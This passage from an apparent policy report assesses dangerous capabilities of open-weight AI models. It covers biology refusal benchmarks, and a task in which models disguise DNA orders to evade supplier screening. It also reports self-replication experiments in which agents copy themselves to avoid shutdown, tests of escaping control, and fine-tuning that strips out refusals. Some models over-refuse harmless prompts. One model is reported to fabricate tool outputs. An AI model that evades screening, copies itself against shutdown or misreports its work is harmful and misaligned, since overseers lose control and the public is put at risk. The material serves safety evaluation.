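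Refusal rates differed widely between the two sets of harmful chemistry requests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 93.9% of the requests in one set and 29.5% in the other, R1-0528 refused 61.0% and 18.5%, and Qwen-2.5-72b refused 53.8% and 1.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has strong safeguards, so its low refusal rate on the second set may mean that many of those requests appeared harmless. A low refusal rate on that set is therefore weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

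### Multi-step tasks in computational biology

SecureBio developed ABC-Bench to test whether a model can do biological work with software. Its three tasks cover some of the steps in turning a sequence file into physical DNA. The model must design short pieces of DNA that a laboratory can order and join into a longer sequence, write a program that makes a laboratory robot join such pieces, and disguise an order so that it passes the checks DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous sequences. Liu and colleagues gave each model a command line, a programming environment and, for two of the tasks, web search.

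For comparison, biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience, and at least two years of Python programming, tried the same tasks without AI and had up to five hours for each. Each model made ten attempts. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and exclude attempts that a model refused.

| Model | Designing DNA pieces | Passing order checks | Programming the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
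| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | Refused | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | Refused | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Human experts (average) | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Kimi K2.5, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, matched GPT-5.4 at programming the robot, but the margins of error are so wide that either model could be considerably better. Kimi was clearly behind Gemini 3.1 Pro at getting past the checks. It can't be compared with GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 on that task because both refused every attempt. Opus 4.6 also refused more than half of its attempts at designing DNA pieces, so its perfect score there covers only the attempts it didn't refuse.

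Claude Sonnet 4 was eight months older than Kimi K2.5 but did better at designing DNA pieces. Kimi K2.5 scored higher on the other two tasks, but the difference was large only on the robot task, where it was still within the margin of error.

The comparison with human experts makes the models look more capable than they are. On the DNA design task, Kimi K2.5 scored 0.75, which put it at the 58th percentile of the 12 experts, and Qwen3.5 scored 0.76, which put it at the 92nd. About four of the experts must therefore have scored almost exactly the same as the two models. Because the experts averaged 0.33, most of the others must have scored close to zero, which is the main reason Kimi K2.5 beat the average.

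Liu and colleagues suggest that the set-up may have lowered people's scores. Experts normally design DNA pieces by hand or with a dedicated program, but ABC-Bench required code, and several participants made programming mistakes. The results show that models can do this work better than many biologists when both have to write code, but this doesn't mean that models are better at molecular biology.

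The researchers also checked whether one model's programs worked on a real robot. A human assistant sent o4-mini photographs of the machine and told it which containers held which liquids. The assistant also set up the equipment, ran o4-mini's program and passed back any error messages, but gave no other help. All three experiments produced the correct DNA, a harmless sequence from a commercial kit. This is unusually direct evidence of practical ability in a model probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. However, the task was routine, had published instructions and didn't require the model to handle the physical set-up.

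### Other evaluations from 2026

Open-weight models released after Kimi K2.5 have been studied less for biology than for cyberattack. SaferAI estimates that GLM-5.2 trails leading closed models by a few months across biology and cyber tasks. CAISI didn't test GLM-5.2's hazardous biological knowledge, but it did test the model's general scientific knowledge, which is a rough indication of it.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, DeepSeek V4-Pro 90.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 90.9%, with standard errors of about two points. GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%. On FrontierScience, which has harder problems from the same three subjects, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and V4-Pro 73.5%, while the three American models scored between 79% and 83%. These gaps are much smaller than those CAISI found in cyber capability. They suggest that a lack of scientific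 knowledge would not prevent these open-weight models from giving dangerous advice. But none of the questions concerns weapons, and a developer could have removed hazardous material from the training data without lowering the scores much.

### Refusal

CAISI tested how often and in how much detail models answered sensitive biology questions, but didn't check whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered much more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than other Chinese models. Publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round refusals, often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

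The largest comparison is SecureBio's BioTIER. Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models on 398 hazardous prompts written by specialists, running each prompt ten times per model. A response counted as a refusal if it left out what the prompt asked for, even if it offered general information. The researchers also used 144 harmless prompts to check whether models refuse too much.

| Model | Hazardous prompts refused |
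|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% |
| GPT-5 | 73.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 47.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 33.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% |

Of the open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b had the highest refusal rate. Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Qwen3-235B Thinking each refused less than 30% of the prompts. Models above the compute thresholds can also have low refusal rates. Google's closed Gemini 2.5 models refused only about 9% to 12% of the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused fewer than GLM-5.2. Refusal depends on the developer's training and filtering decisions, which can differ greatly between models of similar size. In Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests, R1-0528 refused half of one set of biological requests, and DeepSeek-V3-0324 refused an eighth of them.

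Strong safeguards led to refusals of harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of them, while most models answered more than 98%. The refused prompts were mostly about subjects close to the hazardous ones.

Refusal rates for closed models can also change after release. Marshall and colleagues tested four closed models in May 2026 and again in July. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3%, Grok 4.20's fell from 80.2% to 68.0%, and Claude Opus 4.8's stayed the same. Developers can't make such changes to copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

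One permissive model is enough to weaken the protection that other models' refusals provide. DeepSeek-V3.1, whose close relatives R1-0528 and V3.2 have estimated training compute of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, gave substantive answers to 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts. Combining the answers of six models raised the total only to 388. BioTIER doesn't measure whether DeepSeek-V3.1's answers were correct.

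### From test scores to harm

SecureBio's *2025 in Review* calls the relation between benchmark scores and real-world risk an open question, and there were already reasons to doubt that the two are closely related. Shanghai AI Laboratory notes that GPT-4 answered 60% to 75% of WMDP questions correctly, yet earlier studies found that the models they tested gave people no significant advantage over using only the internet.

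The most direct evidence comes from a randomised laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. In it, 153 novices attempted procedures relevant to virology, with or without help from language models. Of those with a model, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. According to Marshall and colleagues, the trial was preregistered and the investigators did not know who was in which group, which makes the result more trustworthy.

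The difference was not statistically significant, and the trial could have missed a sizeable effect because almost everyone failed. If the two groups were about equal in size, the percentages correspond to four and five people. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of having a model then runs from about −9 to +6 percentage points, so models could have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. The trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if models had raised the success rate to roughly 22%, more than three times that of the other group.

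Marshall and colleagues also note signs that people with a model did somewhat better on individual steps. This is plausible, since a model may help with each step but not enough for a beginner to complete all of them.

The trial does show that a model with high test scores doesn't necessarily make novices competent in the laboratory. Even small models were beating the human specialists on WMDP by mid-2025, and R1-0528 was close to experts on ProtocolQA. But a ProtocolQA question clearly describes in writing what went wrong, whereas a beginner in the laboratory has to notice the problem, work out which details matter, describe them to the model and then carry out its advice with little manual skill.

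Hong and colleagues used models from mid-2025. Several leading models of that period, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, have estimated training compute below 10^26 FLOP, so the trial may well have tested models below the Californian and New York thresholds. For open-weight models below 10^25 FLOP, the evidence is indirect. Models from the same period that were no better at troubleshooting than those in the trial would probably not have helped novices more. That reasoning doesn't extend to Kimi K2.5 or the other open-weight models of 2026, which are more capable than their predecessors and haven't been tested in a comparable trial.

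Novices may also be the wrong people to study. In the scheme that Shanghai AI Laboratory uses, experts expect better scientific knowledge to help novices only moderately, and to help skilled individuals and groups with trained researchers and proper facilities considerably more. These people already have the manual skills that most of the trial's participants lacked, so a model's advice could help them more, but the trial provides no evidence on whether it does.

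## How far can models below the thresholds act on their own?

In November 2025, the best open-weight model with estimated training compute below 10^25 FLOP succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The best closed models that month succeeded as often on tasks that take two to five hours. Even much weaker models can copy themselves on a prepared computer when told to. To survive outside the laboratory, a model would also have to find computing resources and keep running while people tried to stop it, which would require it to work reliably for much longer.

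### What a time horizon measures

The most widely used measure of autonomy is METR's time horizon. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a task and times them. It then gives a model tools and has it attempt the same task alone, usually six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long humans take, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time.

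The prediction comes from a logistic curve fitted to the model's successes and failures. If the curve uses the logarithm of task length, it can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Kimi K2 Thinking has a 50% horizon of 58 minutes and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, which gives a k of about 0.88. Its predicted success rate on a four-hour task is then about 22%.

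A time horizon measures how difficult a task a model can do, not how long the model can keep running. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance at every task, and repeated attempts would help with only some of the tasks GPT-5 failed.

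METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. Models do worse on messier tasks, so an hour on this scale probably overstates what a model could do in an ordinary workplace.

### Time horizons of open-weight models

The table shows time horizons in minutes on METR's original set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.0. All six open-weight models were probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The lag is the number of calendar months since the release of the earlier model with a similar 50% horizon.

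| Open-weight model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Leading model at the time | Earlier match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 2 | 0.4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (19) | Below GPT-4 (5) | Over 15 months |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 5 | 1 | o1-preview (22) | GPT-4 (5) | 18 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 18 | 4 | o1 (41) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 (19) | 6 months |
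| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 32 | 4 | o3 (94) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 (30) | 7 months |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 45 | 7 | GPT-5 (138) | o1 (41) | 8 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 58 | 12 | GPT-5 (138) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (56) | 9 months |

Open-weight models caught up a lot between September and December 2024, then fell slightly further behind, though by too little to call a trend. The gap also depends on when the comparison is made. Claude Opus 4.5 came out less than three weeks after Kimi K2 Thinking, and its horizon of 289 minutes was five times as long as Kimi K2 Thinking's.

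Among models probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, OpenAI's closed model o4-mini has the longest time horizon, at 79 minutes. OpenAI released it in April 2025, on the same day as o3, which reached 94 minutes. If Epoch AI is right about o4-mini's training compute, a model below the European threshold was close to the frontier at release. GPT-5, which had the longest horizon in August 2025, is below the Californian and New York thresholds by Epoch AI's speculative estimate.

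These estimates have wide margins of error. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists intervals of 28 to 94 minutes for the original estimate of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon and 68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5's. Kimi K2 Thinking's interval is probably about as wide as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, so its true time horizon could be anywhere from half an hour to an hour and a half.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique from April 2026, argues that intervals this wide hide obvious differences between models. A METR researcher replied that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects all the models together, so differences between them are generally significant. If so, the ranking in the table is more reliable than the minute estimates. The critique's other main complaint, that there are too few long tasks, matters less here because it mostly affects models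 with horizons of many hours.

METR introduced a larger set of 228 tasks in January 2026 but re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some had been far from the frontier at release. None of the six open-weight models has an estimate on the new set. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, to 214 minutes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose by only 7%. If Kimi K2 Thinking's horizon also rose by 7%, GPT-5's would be about 3.5 times as long as Kimi's, instead of 2.4 times.

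Older figures are not comparable with either set. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) gives V3 a horizon of 30 minutes, rather than 18, on an early collection of tasks, but it also puts V3's lag at about six months.

### Reliability and research ability

The 80% horizon is more informative for work in which mistakes have serious consequences. The 50% horizon of DeepSeek's R1-0528 was almost twice V3's, but both models had an 80% horizon of four minutes, so R1-0528 was better at hard tasks but no more dependable on longer ones.

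Kimi K2 Thinking's 80% horizon of 12 minutes was a clear improvement. Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026 leading agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, which puts Kimi between the two. Extending Kimi's curve to 99% reliability gives a horizon of about 20 seconds, but this figure is only illustrative because there are too few very short tasks to measure that part of the curve well.

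METR also recorded why the early DeepSeek models failed. V3 often repeated the same action over and over. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) describes how the first R1 sometimes made up the output of tools it had not used, and could keep trying and failing to fix its own code when starting again would probably have worked better. METR suspected that basic training for work as an agent would help considerably. It spent less than a week adapting its tools to R1, which noticeably improved the model's performance, so the results may understate what a determined user could achieve.

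In the same report, METR used RE-Bench to test whether R1 could do AI research. RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning problems that require experiments, such as making a program run faster or a model more accurate. For comparison, 61 human specialists made 71 eight-hour attempts. On the six problems used for R1, it did about as well as a specialist at the 28th percentile when both had 16 hours. But METR split R1's 16 hours into 32 separate half-hour attempts and kept the best. This method favors a model that occasionally does well, and the result doesn't show that R1 can pursue one line of research for two working days. R1 needed 16 hours to match what o1 did in one, and METR judged it unlikely to speed up AI progress significantly.

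Models that program well can still do poorly when they have to act on their own, as Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests from July 2025 show. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that Alibaba's QwQ-32b scored 90.0% on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, ahead of R1-0528 at 83.8%. On GAIA, which sets practical tasks that require searching, reading files and using other tools, QwQ-32b scored 8.5% and R1-0528 scored 50.3%. Llama 3.1-405B scored 12.1% on GAIA, despite having far more training compute than either. The best GAIA scores were 61.2% for o4-mini and 60.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of the low scores may reflect trouble with the format for calling tools, which further training or better software could fix.

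The laboratory found that no model crossed its early-warning line for "uncontrolled AI R&D", but this is weak evidence about how well the models can do research. Despite its name, the category mainly covers whether a model that appears to follow its developers' goals is secretly pursuing others.

There is much less evidence on the autonomy of newer open-weight models. A commenter on *How far behind are open models* pointed out that METR's last evaluation of a Chinese model tested Kimi K2 Thinking on the older tasks. METR's list of updates to May 2026 contains no later open-weight model, although it includes Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

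GLM-5.2's horizon can be roughly guessed, though it is unclear whether the model was trained with more or less than 10^25 FLOP. If it was six to nine months behind closed models when it was released in June 2026, like the last four models in the table, it would match closed models released between September and December 2025. Their horizons ranged from about two hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the old tasks, to six and a half hours for GPT-5.2, on the new ones. GLM-5.2 had trouble with long simulated network attacks, which is a reason to favour the lower part of this range.

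Moonshot promotes its later Kimi models for coding projects that run for hours or days. Those durations are how long the model runs, so they can't be compared with a time horizon, which is based on how long a task takes a skilled person. A model could work for two days on something that a skilled person would finish in an afternoon.

### The Fudan self-replication experiments

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai carried out the best-known tests of whether small models can copy themselves. In the first study, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), they built agents around Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, both probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. They placed each agent on a computer that already held its weights and software, let it run commands, and told it to replicate itself, with no human help during the trial. A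 trial succeeded if a live, separate copy was running at the end. The Llama agent succeeded in five of its ten trials and the Qwen agent in nine of ten.

Pan and colleagues also report that the agents could use copying to avoid shutdown and to create a chain of copies. They warn that such systems might eventually take control of more and more computers. The trials support only the first step in that scenario. Copying files, starting a program and fixing errors is ordinary system administration, and the researchers supplied the machine, permissions and goal.

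The second study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), extended the test to about 32 systems, with ten trials each. It reports that nine completed the whole process at least once. The agents based on Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 each succeeded in 70% of trials. With only ten trials, that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Qwen2.5-32B was very probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, but whether Mistral-Large was too is undetermined.

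Most of the systems never replicated themselves, and those that did all used a model with an average score above 39 on the study's measure of general capability. Partial progress also varied with the model. Llama 3.3-70B earned 32% more milestone points than Llama 3.1-70B and 371% more than Llama 3.1-8B. Within the Llama 3.1 generation, the 70-billion-parameter model therefore scored about 3.6 times as high as the 8-billion-parameter one. But Llama 3.3-70B is the same size as Llama 3.1-70B, and its advantage comes mainly from better post-training, so developers can improve this ability without much more pre-training compute. Larger models also didn't always do better, since Qwen2.5-32B needed an average of 5.5 fewer steps than the 72-billion-parameter version.

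Shanghai AI Laboratory tested both models from the first Fudan study, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, and reached a much less alarming conclusion. Only certain reasoning models crossed its yellow line for self-replication, which leaves these two in its lowest risk zone. The conclusions probably differ because the two groups define self-replication differently. The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* defines it as deploying a complete working copy on other machines or clusters without human supervision, while the Fudan researchers counted a running copy in their prepared environment as crossing a red line. The laboratory's February 2026 update added a harder test in which the agent has limited computing resources.

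### Staying in operation

The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench, from April 2025, divides replication into four abilities: obtaining resources such as money and computing power, getting the model's weights out of its developer's control, starting a copy on new machines, and keeping that copy running for a long time. The Fudan trials tested part of the third ability.

AISI ran five frontier models on RepliBench, which has 86 tasks in 20 groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best. Its estimated training compute is below the American thresholds but above the European one. It had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups, but on only nine when AISI used the hardest version of each task. AISI concluded that none of the models was a credible threat yet. They could rent cloud computers, for example, but struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting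 copies of themselves.

Allowing ten attempts makes this test lenient, since a model that succeeds only 7% of the time could pass. That success rate is good enough for an action the model can safely repeat, but not for one where a failure alerts somebody or uses up the model's money.

RepliBench's results don't transfer directly to open-weight models, which have an advantage on one of the four abilities, obtaining the model's weights, because theirs are already public and can be downloaded. On the other three, Kimi K2 Thinking might do about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This is an inference from software tasks, on which the two models have nearly the same time horizon.

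The more capable open-weight models also need more memory to run. A model with 32 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 64 gigabytes, which fits on a single large data-centre chip. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and would need about 800 gigabytes even at half a byte each, or at least ten such chips. The models that fit most easily on an ordinary computer are therefore the least able to operate there without human help.

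Models below 10^25 FLOP can already write and repair short programs, set up software, and start a copy of themselves when the resources they need are already in place. Whether the copy keeps running depends on how reliably it works, as does the success of a long network attack. A copy with a 95% chance of getting through each day without a fatal mistake has a 21% chance of lasting a month, compared with 74% for a copy with a 99% daily chance.

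A group of copies could survive even if each copy were less reliable, because the group grows as long as each copy starts more than one successor, on average, before it fails. But every successor needs another machine, which someone must pay for or the copies must use without being noticed.

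## What do tests find when safeguards are removed or a model is trained for harm?

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained copies of it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cyberattack. The copies' refusals almost disappeared. Their biology scores rose substantially, their cyber scores barely changed, and OpenAI judged that they stayed below its High capability tier in both areas. Another study from the same month found that a model is harder to retrain for harm if its developers keep hazardous text out of its training data. But such a model can still use hazardous text in its prompt.

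### Why the released version is not enough

The developer of a closed model can change it after release. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also switch off the filters around it. Refusals are harder to switch off because they are part of the model's own behaviour, but further training can remove them, and even training for a harmless purpose can weaken them by accident.

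Most users lack the skill or motive to remove a model's safeguards, but they may not need either. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. They recommend judging an open-weight model by the highest capability a well-resourced actor could get from it, and treating it as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed model. Z.ai wrote the framework with Concordia AI, so at least one leading developer of open-weight models has endorsed this standard.

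According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers may also be able to use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, which are harder to study directly.

### How OpenAI trained gpt-oss for harm

OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes two kinds of "malicious fine-tuning" applied to gpt-oss. Anti-refusal training teaches the model to comply with unsafe requests, and it brought refusals close to 0% without lowering scores on general benchmarks. Domain-specific training is meant to make the model better at a hazardous subject. For biology, OpenAI trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist data. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

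The company assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and perhaps several million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The study is one of the few worst-case tests of a model whose estimated training compute is below the European threshold.

OpenAI compared the tuned model with o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below High, and with three open-weight models. The table shows the results of its four main biology tests.

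| Test | Expert baseline | Tuned gpt-oss and o3 | Tuned gpt-oss and open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating biological threats | 20% | o3 higher | Within noise of DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking |
| Knowledge that specialists rarely write down | 80% | gpt-oss one point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA without answer options | 54% | o3 higher | gpt-oss slightly above R1-0528 |
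| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | o3 higher | gpt-oss significantly higher |

For TroubleshootingBench, a new benchmark, scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 procedures they had used in the laboratory and that nobody could find online, then described what would happen if someone made a particular mistake. The benchmark's baseline is the 80th-percentile expert score.

The released model scored zero on the long questions because it refused all of them, while the tuned version beat the expert baseline. The tuned model still fell short of the experts on both troubleshooting tests. OpenAI attributes most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browser.

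The small differences in the table mean little. ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so a score near 40% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. The one-point lead over o3 is even less informative, because o3 comes first on that test too in OpenAI's model card, which covers the release version instead of a near-final one.

OpenAI also didn't tune the other open-weight models or give them a browser in these four tests, though it used jailbreaks to get around their refusals. The comparison so far understates what an attacker could do with those models and probably overstates how much gpt-oss adds. SecureBio's four tests were fairer to R1-0528 in one respect, because they included a version with browsing. The tuned gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher than that version on average, and about the same as o3.

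### Why the cyber training achieved little

The cyber-trained model did slightly better than the original on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. It scored three points lower than o3. OpenAI also tested models on five simulated networks, four of them easy, and no model completed any of them without hints.

Removing refusals couldn't improve gpt-oss's results on the cyber tasks because it had never refused them. The browser hardly helped either. The model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most of its failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches too early, and had little to do with security knowledge.

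OpenAI also estimated how far repeated attempts could make up for this. It fitted the curve

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where P(k) is the share of challenges solved within k attempts, p is the success rate of a single attempt and α allows for attempts that resemble one another. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is lower, the model tends to repeat its mistakes, and each extra attempt adds less. The fitted curve reaches 75% on the professional challenges after 367 attempts. That may be feasible for someone searching downloaded code for flaws, but hardly on a live network.

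A more determined attacker might do better than OpenAI, which had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software to train on and used a simple agent program. GLM-5.3 is a reason not to generalise from gpt-oss. Z.ai says the model's large gains over GLM-5.2 in exploitation came from later training alone. A developer has more resources than most attackers, but this shows that a released model's cyber ability can be far below what its base model allows.

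### Absolute and marginal risk

OpenAI assessed gpt-oss by two standards. One is absolute risk, which concerns what the model can do regardless of what else is available. OpenAI's High tier is an absolute standard. In biology, a model reaches it if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the tuned gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or cyber.

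Marginal risk is how much releasing a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. OpenAI emphasised this standard for gpt-oss because it can't intervene once the weights are public. It found that another open-weight model already scored as well or nearly as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, and concluded that the marginal risk of the release was small.

A model's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of models already available, can fall when other models are released. OpenAI first used R1-0528 as its main open-weight comparison for gpt-oss. Partway through the work, Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out and proved competitive with the tuned gpt-oss in biology. This lowered the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss and strengthened the case for release on that basis, though its absolute risk stayed the same.

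The two standards can therefore lead to opposite decisions. A model that could help novices make a biological weapon would have low marginal risk if people could already download an equally capable one. The first open-weight model to do something hazardous fairly well could add a lot of risk even if it stayed below High.

Small marginal increases can also accumulate. Suppose High begins at 50 points on some test and the best open-weight model scores 30. If each release adds three points, every developer can truthfully call its own increase small, but the seventh release reaches 51. For this reason, OpenAI recommends considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Tse and colleagues want developers to periodically review whether the accumulated increase should change what they release.

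### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang for outside reviews of its method. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17, while METR's table lists eight as implemented. The difference may be a recommendation that METR considered only partly addressed.

Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, which was especially important because it was the only one of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baselines. METR asked for further checks, which showed that an earlier version of the test had overestimated models' performance. OpenAI fixed the test and reran all the models. It also added training data that resembled ProtocolQA, stated its assumptions about the attacker, and reported more clearly which failures were due to refusals.

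OpenAI did not adopt every suggestion for getting better performance from the model. For example, reviewers proposed that on every test it generate several answers and keep the best one. OpenAI had done this on only some of the tests and expected little gain from doing it on the rest.

The biggest gap is that nobody outside OpenAI can check the threshold for High. The company has not published how many expert baselines a model would have to beat to reach it, or by how much. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but shared neither the thresholds nor the reasons for them. The tuned gpt-oss scored above the experts on the long questions and below them on both troubleshooting tests. Outsiders can see that these results are mixed, but they cannot verify OpenAI's conclusion that the model is below High.

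METR also had a narrow task. It did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI did not ask it to consider attackers with more resources than the study assumed, or a biotechnology company that retrained the model heavily for legitimate work and then published the result. OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and the first results it showed METR came from o4-mini, not gpt-oss.

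METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account of the review. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, though it removed a comparison with an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request. The review is therefore better evidence on the quality of the experiments than on whether the model was safe to release.

### Keeping hazardous text out of training

Refusals are easy to train away partly because the model still has the knowledge it was trained not to share. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that never learned the material would be harder to misuse. The researchers trained several models of the same design from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they filtered hazardous biology out of the training data.

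The researchers' strictest filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list, removing 8% of those in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. A more precise version passed the suspicious documents to a small language model for a second check. Even when they used this check throughout, filtering took less than 1% as much compute as training.

The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, but changed the test because models could do well by guessing from cues in the answer options. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original questions. One new version left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, the model rated each answer separately, without seeing the others. Random guessing would score about 25% on either new version.

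| Test before further training | Unfiltered model | Strictly filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| WMDP, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| Average of four general benchmarks | 56.1% | 55.5% |

On the harder version, the filtered model did no better than chance, and it lost almost nothing in general ability.

The researchers then trained the models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's summary of the study, reports that the filtered models afterwards still scored below the unfiltered baseline, which was about 36% on the harder version of WMDP. This training ran for 10,000 steps, whereas safeguards that developers add after the main training run usually fail within a few hundred. Training on harmless encyclopedia articles also quickly disabled one of these safeguards, but it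 did not affect the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Another safeguard reduced this ability, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied text together. This weakness matters less if the text is easy to find, since a person could then read it without a model's help, and more if the model can connect or explain documents that the person wouldn't understand.

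OpenAI's filtering was less successful. It roughly halved several biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. The two findings are compatible because halving a dataset leaves many chances to learn the same facts, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the subject completely. Their comparison is also better controlled, because their models differed only in the training data, whereas gpt-oss and o4-mini differ in other ways too.

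It is unclear whether strict filtering would work as well on a large modern model. The filtered models are far weaker than gpt-oss, and the researchers tested only the models' factual knowledge, mostly with multiple-choice questions. They acknowledge that a different attack might recover more of the filtered knowledge. In cybersecurity, filtering may be impractical because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge.

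### What ordinary evaluations miss

An ordinary evaluation of an open-weight model gives a lower bound on what others could get it to do. The released and tuned versions of gpt-oss differed greatly on biology questions that the released model refused, but only slightly in cyber, where it refused nothing, so testers can't apply a single correction to scores from released models. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between models with and without safeguards widens with size, so ordinary tests may be most misleading for the largest models.

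Refusal rates are particularly weak evidence about open-weight models, because a skilled attacker could train the refusals away. The high refusal rate of gpt-oss-120b in BioTIER is evidence of what ordinary users will encounter, but it is little evidence of what such an attacker could get the model to do.

Training a model for harm takes very little compute compared with the legal thresholds. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. By the usual formula, it used

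6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3.05 × 10^8) ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP

which is less than 0.1% of the compute used to train the model and about 800,000 times less than 10^25.

Even OpenAI's well-funded attacker might stay below the compute thresholds in European law. If an H100 chip costs $2 an hour, a million dollars pays for 500,000 hours, or about 9 × 10^23 FLOP at 50% utilisation. That is less than a fifth of the estimated compute used to train gpt-oss-120b. The attacker would count as the provider of a new model after using more than a third of that training compute, which would cost nearly $2 million.

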